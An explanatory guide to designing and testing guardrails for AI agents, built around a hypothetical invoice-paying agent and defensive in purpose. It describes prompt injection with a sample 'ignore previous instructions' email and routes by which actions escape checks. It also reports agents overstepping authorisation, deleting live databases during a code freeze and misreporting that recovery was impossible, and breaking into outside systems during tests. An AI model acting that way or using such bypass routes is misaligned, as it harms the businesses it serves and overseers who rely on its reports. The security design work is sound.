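# Guardrails for AI agents: how to design, specify and test them, and explain them to security teams

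## Agents, guardrails and the people who check them

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by choosing and using tools over several steps. A chatbot can describe an unpaid invoice, while an agent built on the same model, with access to the company's mailbox and bank connection, can also pay it. A guardrail is a control that limits, checks or stops an agent's actions while it runs. An agent that can pay bills can also pay the wrong one, so companies need guardrails for much the same reason they need spending limits and second signatures for staff.

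Agent security is a young field. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public for advice in January 2026, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that worry about those threats is a barrier to adoption. They also agreed that the old principles of cybersecurity still apply, with some adaptation.

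### The agent loop

An agent that pays a company's invoices might be able to read the mailbox where bills arrive, look up vendors and purchase orders, send email, and submit payments through the company's bank. It would run on the same cycle that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The cycle starts with the harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions and context and carries out its tool calls. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request, such as "process today's invoices". The model then produces either a closing message to the user or a tool call. A tool call is a request, written as structured text, to run a named tool with particular values, such as a vendor number, an amount and a bank account. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to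 the context and sends the updated context back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then.

So the model only proposes a payment, and other software makes it. In between, a guardrail can inspect the proposal and stop it (a fixed place for such a check is called an intervention point). The loop also has a weakness, because whatever the agent reads goes into the same context as its instructions. The text of a stranger's invoice ends up a few lines below the company's own rules. Codex gives the items in its opening prompt roles that indicate how much weight each should carry, but the weighing still happens inside the model.

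### What counts as a guardrail

The term "guardrail" comes from chatbots, where it usually meant a filter on the text going in or out. An agent needs more than that. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that tool-using agents need checks on the values in each tool call and on what happens afterwards. *AgentTrust* (2026), which describes a checker for agents' actions, gives the example of a command that erases a disk. The text classifier Llama Guard will rate the command differently depending on the surrounding words, even though what matters is that nobody can undo it.

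Some people also use "guardrail" for training a model to behave well. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) calls training an intrinsic guardrail, which shapes what a model is disposed to do, and contrasts it with external guardrails, which limit what the agent can do whatever its disposition. The word is best kept for the external kind, because training and external controls fail differently. Training makes good behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes rewarding its model Claude for pausing in ambiguous situations, and reports that Claude checks in with the user roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. That is useful, but not reliable enough to serve as a spending limit. *Guardrails Between Agents* also cites tests by Nasr and colleagues, in which attacks got past 12 recent defences,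 most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of those defences were originally reported to let almost no attacks succeed.

Guardrails that operate while the agent runs can be advisory or enforced. An advisory guardrail is an instruction or warning that the model or a person may fail to follow. Software outside the model applies an enforced guardrail, whatever the model decides. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a harness that tells Claude to flag any expense over a hundred dollars. If that is only a sentence in the prompt, the guardrail is advisory. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, allows advisory checks for surfacing doubtful cases, but never as the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

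Having a harness does not guarantee that anything is enforced. Bolin explains that the sandbox in Codex (a walled-off space for running commands) covers only the built-in command-line tool, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own guardrails. In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, Liu (2026) concludes that evaluations should treat the model and its harness as a pair, since many of the risks arise between the model's output and the action that follows.

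### Why a valid login settles so little

Ordinary access control checks who is logged in and what that account may use. For example, it may let one account submit payments and another only view them. This mostly works for staff, because they can rely on their job description and common sense to decide how to use their access.

OpenAI's guide compares three ways of handling an invoice. An employee checks it against the purchase order and the vendor record, and asks someone about any detail that looks odd. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops at anything outside them. An agent interprets the invoice, picks its tools and adapts when information is missing. Now suppose a document-signing subscription needed for invoice processing is about to lapse. The employee recognises that renewing it would be a new commitment and escalates the decision. The conventional software stops. The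 agent may infer that renewing the subscription supports its task, and try to pay.

The access controls may not block the renewal, because the login is valid, the vendor may be permitted and the amount may be within the limit. But a renewal is a contract with legal consequences, and nobody asked the agent to sign one. The employee OpenAI describes is an ideal one, and real employees sometimes renew things they shouldn't. Even so, the company has not decided to renew just because every component allowed it.

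The problem grows with each system the agent can log in to. Finance departments traditionally have one person add a vendor, another approve the bill and a third release the money, so fraud requires accomplices. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, procurement and payments can combine those controls in one identity.

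*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overstep when nothing stops them. Each of its 286 tasks included a specific action that the user had not authorised but that the agent could still take. Across 6,864 runs, with four models and three harnesses, the agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2%. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, harness and settings to 26.6% for the worst. Runs that completed the task were about as likely to include a violation (19.1%), and more reasoning effort made almost no difference.

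The figures show that current models, given access and a reason to use it, do not reliably keep to what the user asked for. They don't mean that a fifth of all invoices will go wrong. Zhang and colleagues built the tasks by expanding 44 documented cases of agents overstepping, so every task contains some pressure to misbehave.

### Three sources of harm

Sometimes the agent simply makes a mistake. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, relays a case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report in which a financial-services company had an agent reconciling anomalies in its ledger, with direct access to the billing databases. When the agent hit a corrupted empty value, the formatting tool it called failed, and the agent repeatedly tried to force a correction. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software, ran up about $50,000 in charges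 and disrupted live transactions. The invoice agent's mistakes would probably be more ordinary, like a misplaced decimal point or two payments for a bill that arrived twice.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in material the agent reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. Anthropic's example is an email telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger. An attacker targeting an invoice agent would naturally put the text in an invoice, perhaps as a line of tiny type saying that the vendor's bank account has changed. The attack works because a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data, a weakness for which Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite Willison.

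An agent can also exceed its authority while pursuing its task, even when no attacker is involved and it has not misread the facts. The subscription renewal is an example. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) traces the problem to how people give instructions. Users rarely list what is off limits, so the agent has to infer it, and it can do damage through steps that make sense for the goal.

The most serious published examples come from testing. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic found that the models showed what it called recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, but found no evidence that they had goals beyond the exercise. It considers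 such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything.

Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that keeping attackers out is not enough. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% when the pressure was a malicious injection. A filter that screens incoming invoices for hostile text won't stop a well-meant renewal, but a hard limit on payments applies equally whether the cause is a mistake, a fraudster or an overeager model. This is a large part of the case for enforced guardrails.

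### Attempts and effects

An attempted action is one the model proposes, and a completed effect is the change in the world if that action goes through. If the invoice agent proposes a $35,000 payment and a guardrail refuses it, the agent has attempted a payment but no money has moved. OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent that reads planted text telling it to install unapproved software and switch off a security test. With the right policies in place, the agent may still waste time or propose a bad change, but the change never reaches the live product.

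An agent's closing message that it has paid a bill is only text from the model, so the payment has to be confirmed in the bank's record. If a payment request times out after the bank has acted on it, a retry pays the vendor twice. Stopping one effect also does not reverse earlier ones. OpenAI describes an agent that reads sensitive customer records and drafts an email. Even if the email needs approval before it is sent, the agent has already read the records, and the data may still leave by another permitted route.

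### Four rules for the invoice agent

Suppose the company sets these rules:

- Rule 1: pay only vendors and bank accounts on the approved list.
- Rule 2: pay no vendor more than $20,000 in a day.
- Rule 3: send no personal data outside the company.
- Rule 4: ask a person before accepting any new contract or renewal.

They look like four of a kind, but no single mechanism can enforce them all.

To enforce Rule 1, software compares the proposed payment's vendor and account number with a list that the agent cannot edit. It has to compare both because, in a common invoice fraud, the fraudster keeps the real vendor's name but changes the account number.

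Enforcing Rule 2 requires a record of earlier payments. If a vendor received $12,000 at nine in the morning, a second $12,000 payment at noon is forbidden, even though the first was allowed and nothing in the second request would reveal the problem. *LEANGUARD* (2026) is a system in which the model proposes actions and separate policy software allows or forbids them. It is based on the observation that whether an action is permissible may depend on the state of the accounts, earlier actions or a prior authorisation, so a well-formed request can still be forbidden.

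Applying Rule 3 requires judging what text means. Software can recognise a social security number by its format, but a sentence about why an employee was on sick leave has no fixed format. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, drawing on work by Glukhov and colleagues, argue that no filter that has to recognise meaning can be complete, and that an attacker can assemble a forbidden output from permitted pieces. The company will therefore want a model to judge outgoing text, and will also want to restrict where the agent can send anything. Rule 3 will also need a written exception for paying freelancers, because taken literally it forbids sending a person's name and account number to the bank.

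Rule 4 requires a human decision, so the guardrail must first detect when one is needed. The lapsing subscription could pass Rules 1 and 2 if its vendor is on the list and the price is modest. The guardrail therefore needs another fact, such as whether an existing contract or purchase order covers the payment, and must hold the payment until someone decides.

### The people involved

The builder of such an agent, who connects the model to its tools, rarely decides whether it goes live. The builder needs rules exact enough to turn into software and a reason with each refusal. OpenAI warns that brittle controls push users towards less governed alternatives.

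The security architect decides where the controls go and what the agent can reach. For the invoice agent, the architect maps every path from anything an outsider can write, starting with the invoices, to any action that matters, and marks the control on each path.

The team that watches alerts gets involved after something has happened. It first needs to know whether the agent's action was blocked or went through, since a refused payment can wait until morning but a missing $20,000 needs immediate attention. It also needs separate ways to stop the agent and to cancel its credentials. OpenAI points out that ending a task may leave a login token valid elsewhere, and that cancelling a credential does not stop work already under way.

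The risk owner is the manager who answers for the losses. They need to know, in plain words and with a money figure, what the agent could still do with every enforced guardrail working (its blast radius). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations to define risk ownership in their policies and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Paying invoices does not easily fit that description, so a risk owner who approves an agent to do it should know that the decision goes beyond the agencies' advice.

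The auditor checks the system last and should not have to rely on the builder's claims. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker compromises a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, inherits the agent's excessive privileges and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action carries a trusted identity. A log entry showing that the invoice agent paid a vendor is therefore weak evidence that the payment was legitimate. The auditor needs a record that the agent cannot alter, showing who started the task, which rule the guardrail applied and what the bank did.

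## The categories of guardrail and the points where they act

Six categories of guardrail could hold the invoice agent to its four rules. Prompt instructions are sentences in the text the model reads. Limits on access use the agent's login, its network connection or the bank account's settings to restrict what it can reach. Written rules are conditions that software checks against each proposed action. Judging models estimate whether a piece of text or a proposed action is acceptable. Human approval holds an action until a person decides whether to allow it. Detection with response looks for trouble after the agent has acted, and stops the agent or withdraws its access if it finds any.

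| Category | Where it acts | Enforced or advisory | Rules it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instructions | In the model's context, before it proposes anything | Advisory | None alone; they reduce attempts to break all four |
| Limits on access | At the login, the network and the bank | Enforced | Rule 1; Rule 2 if the bank can cap payments per vendor; the part of Rule 3 about where data can go |
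| Written rules | Between the proposed tool call and its execution | Enforced, provided the harness obeys the verdict | Rules 1 and 2; for Rule 4, catching payments that no contract or purchase order covers |
| Judging models | On incoming text, outgoing text or a proposed action | Advisory, unless software blocks on the judgement (which can still be wrong) | Rule 3; spotting renewals for Rule 4 |
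| Human approval | At a pause before the action runs | Enforced if software holds the action until someone answers | Rule 4 |
| Detection with response | After the action, in logs and bank records | Too late for the first breach; enforced against later ones once it cuts off the agent | A backstop for all four |

### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest guardrail to add is to paste the four rules into the agent's standing instructions. This is worth doing because an agent that has Rule 4 in its context is more likely to ask about a renewal before it tries to pay, which avoids a refused payment and a retry. Instructions also cover situations that nobody can write a condition for, such as "check with accounts if anything about the invoice looks odd". OpenAI says instructions should guide the agent's planning and prompt it to escalate, but calls instructions alone "a weak defense".

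The weakness arises because instructions share a context with everything else the agent reads, which can include an attacker's text, as Microsoft pointed out when it launched a format for agent policies in June 2026. The model computes its output from all of this text at once. Any labels marking the company's text are input too, and training only makes the model likely to respect them. No separate component checks the model's output against Rule 1. So if a line in an invoice states that the approved list has changed, the model will sometimes act on that line instead of Rule 1. Stronger wording can make this less likely but can't rule it out.

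An instruction can also fail without an attacker. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose tools let people create software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a declared "code and action freeze", wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. According to SaaStr's first-hand account, the agent kept changing code during freezes despite eleven separate warnings in capital letters. Development and production also shared a single database, which Lemkin's team had not realised, so the agent had direct access to live data.

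The agent then told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, but he got the data back. The agent also said it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results. That explanation is text generated by the model, so it is poor evidence of what went wrong. The lack of an enforced freeze is much better established, because SaaStr says Replit's architecture made one impossible.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. The separation matters most here because an agent confined to the development database cannot delete the live one, however it interprets its instructions. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

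Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, describes a later case at the company PocketOS. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted a production database in nine seconds. It could list the exact safety rules it had broken, so a clearer prompt would probably not have helped.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is a package of controls for agents. According to maxrave.dev's *Agent Governance Toolkit treats AI agent safety like infrastructure*, the toolkit's documentation reports a policy violation rate of 26.67% in simulated attacks when safety relied on prompts, and 0.00% when software enforced the policy. The first figure is believable, but the zero deserves less weight because Microsoft was testing its own product. If the test counted only actions that the rules forbid as violations, software that applies those rules would almost automatically score zero.

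### One payment through eight intervention points

A guardrail has to act at a particular point in the agent's loop. Microsoft's launch post describes customers combining content filters, checks embedded in application code and the hooks that each agent-building framework provides. Teams had to rewrite the same policy for every framework, and security staff had no single place to read it. Existing policy engines, the programs that evaluate written rules, could give firm answers but did not specify when in an agent's loop to give them.

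Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* attempts to standardise this by defining eight intervention points, the facts that each check receives and the form of its verdict. Microsoft calls the software that runs the agent the "host", which for the invoice agent means the harness. At each point the harness pauses, submits the facts and waits for a verdict. The specification is still in public preview, so its details may change.

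When an agent handles a $12,000 bill from an approved vendor, the harness first submits its configuration at `agent_startup`, before the session begins. A policy could block startup if the vendor list has failed to load. The `input` check covers the user's request, "process today's invoices". The `pre_model_call` check covers everything about to go to the model, including the standing instructions and the tool descriptions. The model responds with a tool call to read the mailbox. That response goes through `post_model_call` before the harness acts on it, and the tool call goes through `pre_tool_call` before the tool runs.

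The invoice first appears at `post_tool_call`, after the mailbox tool returns the email and before the harness passes it to the model. This is the natural place to look for injected instructions. A filter at `input` alone would miss them, because the invoice did not come from the user. The next `pre_model_call` includes the invoice text. The model then proposes a payment, and a guardrail at `post_model_call` can check that proposal.

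At the second `pre_tool_call`, the harness submits a request to pay a specific vendor $12,000 at a specific account. Rules 1 and 2 belong here, at the last point before the money moves, because no later check can recall the payment. If the payment runs, the bank's reply goes through `post_tool_call`, where a policy could remove account details before the model receives them. The agent's closing message goes through `output`, and `agent_shutdown` covers the end of the session, for logging and audit.

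### Snapshots, manifests and verdicts

The harness submits a bundle of facts called the snapshot. It has to be complete each time because the engine stores nothing between calls. For the $12,000 payment, it must include the vendor's total for the day (Rule 2) and any contract or purchase order that covers the bill (Rule 4). The engine can add results from classifiers or judging models before it evaluates the policy, so a written rule can use these results.

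A guardrail that keeps no memory is easier to audit, because resubmitting the same snapshot under the same policy should produce the same verdict months later. Microsoft adds that this holds only if any outside components also return the same results. A judging model may not, so the auditor also needs its original answer.

The manifest is the file that connects each intervention point to a policy. This fragment adapts the email example in Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* to a payment tool:

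```yaml
agent_control_specification_version: "0.3.1-beta"
metadata:
  name: invoice-agent
tools:
  submit_payment:
    id: submit_payment
    type: Tool
policies:
  payment_policy:
    type: rego
    query: data.invoice_agent.verdict
    bundle: ./policy                    # folder with the rules
intervention_points:
  pre_tool_call:
    policy:
      id: payment_policy
    tool_name_from: $.tool_call.name    # which tool is called
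    policy_target_kind: tool_args
    policy_target: $.tool_call.args     # vendor, account, amount
```

The `policies` block points to a separate folder of rules written in a policy language called Rego. The `intervention_points` block makes the engine evaluate these rules before each tool call and specifies where in the snapshot to find the tool's name and the proposed values. The manifest doesn't contain the vendor list or the $20,000 limit, so a reviewer who reads only this file can see where the check happens but not what it forbids.

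The engine returns one of five verdicts. `allow` lets the harness proceed, and `warn` does too, but the harness should record or show a warning. `deny` blocks the action, `escalate` sends it to a person, and `transform` replaces the proposed content with an altered version. (Microsoft's launch post listed only the first four and treated redaction as a separate effect, so older examples may not match.) For the invoice agent, a second $12,000 payment to the same vendor on the same day should get `deny`, and an unapproved renewal should get `escalate`. `transform` suits an outgoing email that is still usable after software removes a social security number. It would be a bad choice for payments, since cutting a $35,000 payment to $20,000 would leave the bill only partly paid.

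When something breaks, the engine fails closed, meaning it blocks the action. In Microsoft's tutorial, the reader causes a failure by pointing `tool_name_from` at a field that doesn't exist, and the engine blocks the call. An `escalate` verdict must also end in a block if there is no approval system to handle it. Microsoft reserves reason codes beginning `runtime_error:` for such failures and forbids their use in policies, so the people on call can tell a broken guardrail from a forbidden payment.

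Failing closed doesn't help when a policy check runs without error but is missing data. The tutorial's policy allows any email that no rule catches. Suppose a builder copies that pattern for payments, with a rule that denies any payment taking the day's total above $20,000, and the harness leaves the total out of the snapshot. In Rego, a condition that refers to a missing value doesn't match, so the rule doesn't deny the payment and the policy allows it without an error. A payment policy should therefore deny by default and allow a payment only when every fact the policy needs is present.

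### The Agent Control Standard

The Agent Control Standard is a separate project with a similar name. People at the security company Zenity coordinated the project, which became public on 27 May 2026. In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that the Standard had become part of its work. OWASP is a foundation best known for its lists of common software security risks.

Microsoft's format centres on a file of policies and an engine that evaluates them. The Standard instead defines the messages that pass between an agent and a separate program, the Guardian Agent, which rules on its actions. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) describes the mechanism as a hook, which is code that the agent's host runs before an action to give the Guardian Agent enough context to decide. Fogel works at Pillar Security, a founding contributor that is building the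 Standard into its products, but the basic design also has support elsewhere. Resilient Cyber reports that Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and other coding agents have adopted their own hooks.

Agent Control Standard v0.1.0 has three layers. Instrument defines the hooks and five possible decisions, which are allow, deny, modify, ask and defer. It has 16 hooks, compared with Microsoft's eight points, including extra ones for events such as storing a memory or starting a sub-agent. Trace records each step in formats that security teams' monitoring tools already accept. Inspect provides an inventory of the agent's parts, which the project calls an Agent Bill of Materials.

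The inventory lists the agent's models, tools, memory stores and knowledge sources, along with the tool servers and other agents it connects to. Each model's entry includes its version and provider, and each tool's entry includes the kind of action it can take, such as deleting files. OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM*, part of its Agent Observability Standard, has much the same design, so a security team may see this inventory under two names.

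An inventory matters because an approval applies to a particular set of parts. Suppose the company tested its invoice agent with one model and a bank connector that could only submit payments. If the supplier swaps the model, or an update lets the connector add new payees, the company is running an agent that nobody has assessed. Under the Standard, an agent that supports Inspect sends its full inventory once per session, before it handles any content, and the Guardian Agent can refuse a session that includes a banned part. With the optional Inspect-Dynamic, the agent also reports each change during the session, so the Guardian Agent can block a swap. Without those reports, the Guardian Agent keeps applying its rules as if an unreported swap had not happened.

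The Agent Control Standard's mandatory core includes the basic hooks and decisions, but the Trace records and the inventory are optional. A supplier can therefore conform to the Standard without offering either, so a buyer should ask which optional profiles the product supports.

### How an action escapes the check

Both designs depend on the harness to supply an accurate snapshot, because the engine has no other information about the world. A false snapshot produces a wrong verdict with no sign of error. The day's total for Rule 2 should come from the bank's ledger, and the purchase order from the purchasing system. If the harness fills in either from the model's own account of events, the guardrail again depends on the model being right. Timing can also cause a wrong verdict. If two $12,000 payments are checked at the same time, each with a snapshot showing nothing yet paid, both will pass.

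The harness must also enforce the verdict. Microsoft's engine returns a verdict but cannot block an action itself. The tutorial uses a helper function that runs the tool only when the verdict permits it. A developer who calls the payment tool directly skips the check and sees no error.

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, which covers the toolkit before the Specification became its policy layer, describes a worse case. With no policies loaded, that version allowed everything, yet its dashboard could still show the agent as "governed". A refused test payment is therefore evidence of enforcement in a way that the dashboard label is not.

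Other escapes use a route that the check does not cover. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* warns that a tool registered under an unexpected name bypasses rules that refer to tools by name, and recommends blocking every tool that the policy does not recognise. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* documents a gap in a product already on sale. Administrators can set a tool to always run, always ask or always be denied. GitLab applies those settings to agent workflows in a programmer's editor, but not to workflows on the automated servers that build and test code. GitLab also notes that an agent may try an alternative approach after a person rejects a tool call. For the invoice agent, that could mean opening the bank's website in a browser, which would not trigger the check on `submit_payment`.

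Sometimes every step is allowed but the combination does harm. In Microsoft's example, an agent that may read a customer database and post to Slack, the workplace chat service, can publish the customer list without breaking either rule. The Specification has a partial answer. The harness labels the data the agent has read, and the manifest gives each tool a clearance. A policy could then block the invoice agent from sending an outside email once it has opened a personnel file. This works only as well as the harness labels the data.

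The agent can reach the same bank account through the browser, through the renamed tool or by skipping the helper function, which is why OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. If the bank pays only registered accounts and caps each vendor at $20,000 a day, Rules 1 and 2 hold whichever route the request took and whether or not the harness can be trusted. For the same reason, the enforceable part of Rule 3 belongs at the points where data leaves the company's network.

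But the bank has less information than the harness. It receives only an account number and an amount, so it can't tell whether a payment settles an old bill or accepts a new contract. Rule 4 therefore has to stay at the tool call, where software can look up the purchase order. If that check fails, the company may be bound by a renewal it never chose, but the bank will still pay only approved vendors, and no more than $20,000 a day in total.

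## Limits on what an agent can reach

A payment cap enforced by the bank works without anyone judging whether a particular payment is sensible. The same is true of a login that can't open the payroll files, or a network with no route to unknown servers. Clever wording in an invoice doesn't weaken these limits, because they don't depend on interpreting the invoice. They must be set up correctly, though, and in 2026 some of the best-resourced organisations in AI discovered that theirs were not.

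### An identity of its own

Giving an invoice agent an accounts clerk's password is the quickest way to connect it, but the agent can then do everything the clerk can, and the bank cannot tell the agent's payments from the clerk's. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that people now routinely share logins with agents, and considers this especially harmful in areas like finance, where a company must be able to prove who did what. Running the agent on the clerk's laptop under the clerk's account has much the same effect, even if nobody hands over a password.

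The alternative is to register the agent as a separate actor. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, listing it in a trusted registry and refusing any agent or key not listed there. Someone also has to compare the registry with the agents running, since a forgotten agent may still have a working key.

Giving an agent its own identity creates a new problem if services check only that identity. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a user who isn't allowed to delete firewall logs asks an agent that installs software patches to do it, and the agent, which has permission, deletes them. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy. The invoice agent would be one if an intern who may only view bills could have it pay them. Each request therefore has to identify both the person and the agent, and should succeed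 only if both have permission. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, adds that logs should record the person, the agent and the running program separately, never as one shared account.

There is still no settled way to identify an agent. In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* asked the public whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only as long as a task. OpenAI favours combining the two, with an identity that covers the agent's software, the running program and the current task. This would help an auditor who wants to see either everything the invoice agent did in March or only what it did for one batch of bills.

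### Credentials for one task

When a clerk asks the agent to process today's invoices, the company's identity system can issue a task token. This is a signed piece of data recording who started the task, which agent is running it and what it may involve. In the arrangement OpenAI describes, the harness exchanges the task token for narrower credentials that expire quickly, each intended for a specific resource and action. The invoice agent would get one credential for reading the invoice mailbox and another for submitting payments. The payment credential might contain these fields:

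```json
{
  "sub": "clerk-117",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "scope": "payments:submit",
  "task": "invoices-2026-12-04",
  "exp": 1796375100
}
```

The outer `sub` field identifies the clerk, and `act` identifies the agent acting for them. `aud` identifies the only service that should accept the credential, so the mail server would reject it. `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since 1970, here 09:05 UTC on 4 December 2026. Changing any field invalidates the signature.

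Authority should shrink at each exchange. Under Bhushan's rule, a tool or sub-agent must never get more authority than its parent had. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, a specification that can limit a credential to, for example, one payment of $12,000 to one vendor instead of "submit payments" in general. This helps only if the vendor and amount come from the purchasing system, because a hijacked model that supplies them itself gets a credential for whatever payment it proposes.

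The model never needs to see these credentials. A credential broker, software that stores and issues them, can attach the right one after the model proposes a tool call. An injected instruction to reveal the bank password then fails because the password is not in the model's context. The older practice is to give the agent an API key, a fixed secret string that grants access to a service. NIST notes that anyone who obtains such a key can use it, that it gives broad access to the service, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

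A broker prevents credential theft but not misuse. A hijacked agent doesn't need to steal the payment credential if it can propose a payment and have the broker attach the credential. Similarly, short expiry times stop a thief who copied yesterday's credential, but not a hijacked agent that gets a new one with each task.

### Only approved tools

A tool registry lists the tools a company has approved, and a gateway is a program that every tool call passes through. The gateway offers the agent only the tools registered for it and refuses calls to anything else. The invoice agent needs to read the invoice mailbox, look up vendors and purchase orders, send email and submit payments. It does not need to add vendors, and leaving out the tool for adding them protects Rule 1 better than telling the agent not to use it.

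Approval should cover individual actions, because a single product may offer several with very different risks. An email connector, for example, might let an agent create forwarding rules as well as send messages. A hijacked agent could use a forwarding rule to leak future invoices long after its session ended. OpenAI recommends recording an owner and an expected effect for each capability. Any new action added by an update should stay blocked until the owner has reviewed it.

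The Australian Signals Directorate recommends restricting agents to approved tools, identified by version as well as name. It warns that attackers publish malicious tools under names that resemble legitimate ones, and that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. With a registry of approved tools, a person decides in advance which tools an agent can use.

The gateway controls only the calls that go through it. If the agent can run commands and open its own network connections, it can bypass the gateway.

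### Files, programs and the network

The sandbox should restrict which files the agent can read or change and which programs it can start. The invoice agent has no reason to run commands, so the simplest restriction is to give it no command line. But it has to open attachments from strangers, and the software that reads them may have security flaws. That software should run in a container that holds only the file it is reading, with no stored credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends isolating agents where they cannot write to the logs, which matters because an auditor will later rely on those logs.

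Egress controls restrict where programs can send network traffic. The safest method is to block every destination except those on an approved list. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company now does this on its own computing clusters. The invoice agent's list would contain the model provider, the mail server, the purchasing system and the payment service. With no route to the open web, the agent cannot reach the bank's website through a browser, and malicious code in an attachment cannot send files directly to an attacker's server.

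A list of allowed destinations does not control what the agent sends to them. The mail server has to be on the list, and it can deliver to anyone. The email tool therefore needs its own limit, such as accepting only recipients in the vendor records or the staff directory. The model provider is also outside the company and, as OpenAI notes, may receive prompts, retrieved material and tool results. If an invoice contains a freelancer's home address, the agent may breach Rule 3 just by reading the invoice, unless the rule has an exception for the provider.

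### A limit at the payment service

If the bank cannot cap payments per vendor, the company can build a small payment service that holds the bank login and accepts requests from the agent. The service keeps its own list of approved accounts and its own running totals. When a $12,000 request arrives, the service reserves that amount against the vendor's $20,000 daily limit before considering the next request. A second $12,000 request that day then fails because only $8,000 is left.

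Anyone who can edit the vendor list or the cap can undo the limit. The agent's credentials must not allow changes to those settings, and ideally the builder's should not either.

Rule 2 also has a gap because it caps payments to each vendor but not the total. A company with 150 approved vendors could pay out $3 million in a day without breaking it. The payment service should also have an overall daily cap set a little above the company's normal spending, say $100,000 for this company.

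### What a hijacked agent could still do

Suppose an attacker gains complete control of what the model writes, while all these limits work as intended. The agent could still do the following:

| Harm still possible | What limits it |
|---|---|
| Paying approved vendors money the company does not owe | $20,000 a day per vendor and $100,000 a day in total |
| Emailing private data to a vendor or to the wrong colleague | The recipient list, and how much the agent's credentials let it read |
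| Accepting a contract or renewal by email | None of these limits, beyond the choice of recipients |
| Leaving real bills unpaid, or reporting payments that never happened | None of these limits, though the bank's records would reveal it |

The agent can pay only accounts the company has already approved, so an outside fraudster gains little from the payments. But a dishonest vendor could collect $20,000 a day, or $100,000 in a working week, until somebody noticed. Such a vendor is also well placed to mount the attack, because the agent has to read its invoices.

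The remaining harm is serious, but much smaller than if the agent had a clerk's full login and an open internet connection. With those, it could add vendors if the clerk could, and send the contents of the clerk's mailbox anywhere. Reducing the harm further requires checks on individual actions, particularly for Rules 3 and 4, where access limits help least.

### Safe tools that are dangerous together

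The agent that can publish a customer list on Slack has a pair of tools that are dangerous together. OpenAI gives another example, a command line and unrestricted network access, which together can bypass higher-level controls.

Each tool in such a pair can pass a careful review. The mailbox tool only reads mail, and the email tool sends whatever text it receives, like any mail program. The leak exists only when one agent has both tools, because data can pass between an agent's tools through the model's context. Whatever the mailbox tool returns goes into that context, and the model can copy anything there into an email.

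The invoice agent's mailbox contains both private information and text written by strangers. With one tool, the agent therefore reads private data and may also read an attacker's instructions, which could tell it to send that data out with the email tool. The recipient list limits where the agent can send the data, but a vendor on the list could be the attacker.

Reviewing combinations of tools takes more work than reviewing each tool separately. Five tools make 10 pairs and 20 tools make 190, and some harmful sequences need three or more tools. One shortcut is to mark each tool that brings in outside text, reads private data, or can send data or spend money. Any agent whose tools cover all three abilities needs a closer look, and every new tool should trigger a review of the whole set.

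Splitting the agent can break up a dangerous combination. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on what passes between them. For example, one agent could read invoices and pass only the vendor number, invoice number, amount and date to a second agent that makes the payments. An instruction injected into an invoice could still make the reading agent report the wrong amount, but the instruction itself could not reach the paying agent, provided software rejects anything that isn't a valid number or date. Adding a free-text "notes" field would let instructions through again. The drawback of the split is that the paying agent can no longer spot odd wording in an invoice.

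### Boundaries that failed in 2026

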